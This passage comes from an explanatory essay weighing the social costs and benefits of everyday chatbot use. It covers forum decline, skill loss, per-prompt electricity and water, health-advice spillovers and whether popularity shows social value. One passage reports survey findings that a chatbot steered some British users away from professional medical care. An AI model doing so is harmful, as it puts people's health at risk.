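To test this properly, researchers could recruit most of the final-year students in a university department and ask how much each would need to be paid to give up chatbots for a month in three cases: alone, when the others were also giving them up, and as part of a decision that covered everyone. They should ask separately about job applications, coursework, recipes and personal advice, and include students who don't use chatbots. A trap seems most likely for job applications, because polished letters from other applicants make an unpolished one look worse. It seems least likely for recipes, because a chatbot's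 advice on using up leftover rice is just as good if nobody else asks for it, whereas TikTok is worth less to a student whose friends leave.

The result would also show how much the need to keep up with others inflates the national estimate of chatbots' value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each person about giving up AI while everyone else kept it, as in the first row of the social media table. The overstatement could be anything from almost nothing to most of the total, depending on the mix of uses.

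### Websites that lose their visitors

An answer on a public forum can help thousands of strangers who later search for the same thing, while only the person who asked sees a chatbot's answer. Chatbots learned a good deal from such forums, so if people stop posting there, future chatbots may have less to learn from, and people who prefer the forums will find fewer new answers.

The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) found that activity fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the average quality of posts didn't change. This suggests that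 the decline wasn't limited to repetitive questions, which would have been harmless to lose. By the end of 2025, the number of new questions each month was more than 90% below its peak, although the decline had begun before ChatGPT.

Other sites have declined less. Gordon Burtch and colleagues (2024) found no similar decline in programming communities on Reddit, and suggested that people go there partly for each other's company. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human visits had fallen by about 8% in a year, and blamed AI answers and social video. A lost visit matters little if the reader gets the same facts from a chatbot. The larger danger is that fewer visitors will become editors or donors, though there is much less evidence of this so far.

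AI summaries in search results probably matter more here than chatbots, because more people read them. In browsing data that Pew Research Center collected in March 2025, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to search pages with a summary and 15% of visits to those without one. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than others, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. But a recipe writer who depends on advertising income probably couldn't keep publishing if half her readers stopped at the summary.

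### Do adults lose skills?

Losing a skill first harms the person who loses it. It also harms others when they depend on that skill, for example when a nurse has to calculate a dose during a computer failure or an editor no longer notices a chatbot's mistake.

There is little evidence of lasting skill loss among adults. The short mathematics and reading trials described earlier found that people performed worse just after losing access to AI, but they didn't test anyone months later. The best-known workplace study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), concerns doctors rather than chatbot users. It looked at colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Doctors may have become less alert, but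 the study wasn't randomised, so changes in workload or in which patients were examined without AI could also explain some of the fall.

There is better evidence that people rely on chatbots too readily. Tangermann's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* describes research on "cognitive surrender", the habit of accepting an answer without thinking it through. The term comes from experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the University of Pennsylvania, who gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and secretly set the chatbot to answer some correctly and others incorrectly. People with the chatbot were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

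On those figures, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy if the chatbot was right more than about 38% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, average accuracy would rise by 23 points. So relying on it could make sense for an individual user, especially on questions she would often get wrong herself.

Many people now consult the same few models, which creates an additional problem for society. If 1,000 charity workers match donors by hand, they make 1,000 different sets of mistakes. If they all accept the same bad rule from one chatbot, none of them will notice the mistake by comparing their work with a colleague's. Shaw and Nave's puzzles don't measure this. They were also designed to fool people, so they are weak evidence of how often a cook would accept a recipe with far too much salt.

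### How much electricity and water does a daily user need?

One of the most detailed published figures comes from Google, which reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. The electricity figure includes cooling and idle machines kept ready in case demand rises. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given a similar figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining how the company calculated it.

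Take someone who sends 20 text prompts every day, which is a lot for an ordinary user:

**20 prompts × 0.24 watt-hours × 365 days = about 1.75 kilowatt-hours a year**

| | One user, one day | One user, one year | A billion users, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4.8 watt-hours | 1.75 kilowatt-hours | 1.75 terawatt-hours |
| Water for cooling | 5 millilitres | 1.9 litres | 1.9 billion litres |

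The daily amount is about a teaspoon of water and enough electricity to run a 100-watt television for three minutes. A year's electricity costs about 30 cents at typical American prices, and generating it on an average American grid releases about 0.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of $190 in damage per tonne, those emissions cost other people about 13 cents a year. The median chatbot user would want $11.48 to go without the service for a month, which is far more than the climate cost for a whole year.

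Prompts from a billion such users would use an average of 200 megawatts of electricity, roughly a fifth of a large nuclear reactor's output. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, so these prompts would account for around 0.4% of that.

The true figure could be much higher. A median leaves out the effect of a few very long requests, and newer models often generate pages of hidden reasoning before they answer. Google's figure also excludes images, video and the water that power stations use. But if the average prompt used ten times as much electricity, the climate cost would still be only about $1.30 per user a year, and the billion users would need about 4% of the 2024 total.

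Companies also use electricity to train a model before anyone uses it, and that amount doesn't rise with each prompt. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 310 gigawatt-hours to train. Spread over a year of prompts from the billion users, that would add less than a fifth to the electricity for each prompt. If a later model took ten times as much, training it would use more electricity than all of those prompts. Companies also train many models that the public never sees.

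Agents use far more electricity than chats. The programmer Simon Couch estimated in early 2026 that his typical Claude Code session used about 41 watt-hours, as much as the daily user's prompts over eight days. Giving up recipe questions would therefore save very little electricity, but a company that runs thousands of agents around the clock could save a lot by stopping the useless ones.

People who live beside a data centre take little comfort from the small global average. In Quinnipiac's poll, 65% of Americans opposed one in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026. It was about the same among heavy AI users, at 60%. Residents may be right to object if their bills rise or their wells run low, but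 everyday text prompts are probably a small part of what those data centres do.

### Who else benefits?

Chatbots can give expert-like help to people who couldn't afford an expert. Most of the benefit goes to the user, so the surplus estimate already includes it, but some goes to other people. For example, a carer who learns that two of her father's medicines shouldn't be taken together can protect him, and a patient who learns that her cold needs no treatment frees an appointment for someone else.

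OpenAI reported in January 2026 that about seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT took place outside normal clinic hours, which suggests that some users had nobody else to ask. But better access may not be the main reason people use chatbots for health questions. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,093 British adults and found that one in seven had used a chatbot instead of contacting a family doctor or another National Health Service provider. They did so largely out of convenience and curiosity, and a significant minority said the chatbot had steered them away from professional care.

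The effect on other patients depends on how many people correctly decide whether they need an appointment. Suppose 100 people skip a ten-minute appointment and 90 of them didn't need it. Those 90 appointments free 15 hours for other patients. If each of the remaining ten gets sicker and later needs an extra hour and a half of care, that cancels the gain. For people who lack access to experts, the evidence that chatbots help is promising when trained clinicians use AI, as in Kenya, but weak when members of the public use a chatbot alone.

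Users can also pass on what they learn. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots, while 63% of adults under 50 do, so many older people could benefit from a relative asking a chatbot for them. No good study seems to have measured how often this happens. Chatbots could also lead people to ask each other less. In the trial that blocked AI for two weeks, some people started asking relatives and colleagues the questions they would have put to ChatGPT.

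The best evidence that AI can spread knowledge comes from the customer support firm whose newer agents improved most with an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from past conversations which responses worked, so it passed on some of the best agents' methods to beginners. When the system broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they got it, so they had learned something. This is strong evidence, but only for one employer and one kind of job. It also contradicts the idea that people who use AI always lose skills.

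Finally, revenue from everyday use could help pay for scientific uses of AI, which the public is most hopeful about. Of the 13 areas in Annenberg's surveys, medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to do good than harm (57% and 16%). Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and scientists can pay only $200 million. The company will build it only if other customers cover the remaining $800 million, and those customers might be people who want help with emails.

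This argument works only if those customers bring in more than they cost to serve. Given OpenAI's expected losses, investors rather than email writers may be paying for much of the research. Everyday use might still help by persuading investors that the company has a future. But a company could also spend the money on advertising or romantic companions instead of research, and everyday requests use chips that scientists also need. Google paid for AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, when most of its money came from advertising. So a popular product can support valuable science, though this example doesn't show that chatbots are doing so now.

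### Does popularity prove social value?

People's use of chatbots is a reasonable sign that they are good for society when that use affects hardly anyone else. A cook who asks for a recipe gets her dinner, costs other people a fraction of a cent in pollution and isn't competing with anyone. The main loss is a visit to a recipe website. The inference fails for a job application, where one applicant's gain may be another's loss, and for a teenager's AI subscription that parents buy only because other parents have. It also fails when someone asks a question in a private chat that would have helped thousands of people on a public forum.

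People can also use a technology without approving of it. In an April 2026 survey by King's College London (2026), 43% of British respondents agreed they would use AI in the future, but only 24% thought it was positive for humanity.

Users can be right that chatbots benefit them even if the total effect on society is bad. A driver who adds to a traffic jam can still be right that her car will get her home faster than walking. Harm to society therefore wouldn't show that users are fools or addicts, though the essay from The Cut that Belshaw quotes lists new insults such as "sloppers" and "botlickers" for people who seem "hopelessly dependent on the mediocre platform". In the experiment with parents, 77.6% agreed both that AI would help their child now and that they worried about its long-term effects. They seem to have understood the dilemma well, and telling them more about the risks didn't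 resolve it.

Some users misjudge how much AI helps them. The programmers thought it had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and the Turkish pupils didn't notice they had learned less. Researchers found these mistakes by comparing people's beliefs with their results, and a data centre's electricity use could not have revealed them. Better information can help someone who is wrong about her own benefit, but families who are only trying to keep up with others need a rule that applies to all of them, such as a school's decision to allow an AI tutor that gives hints and to ban chatbots that do the homework.
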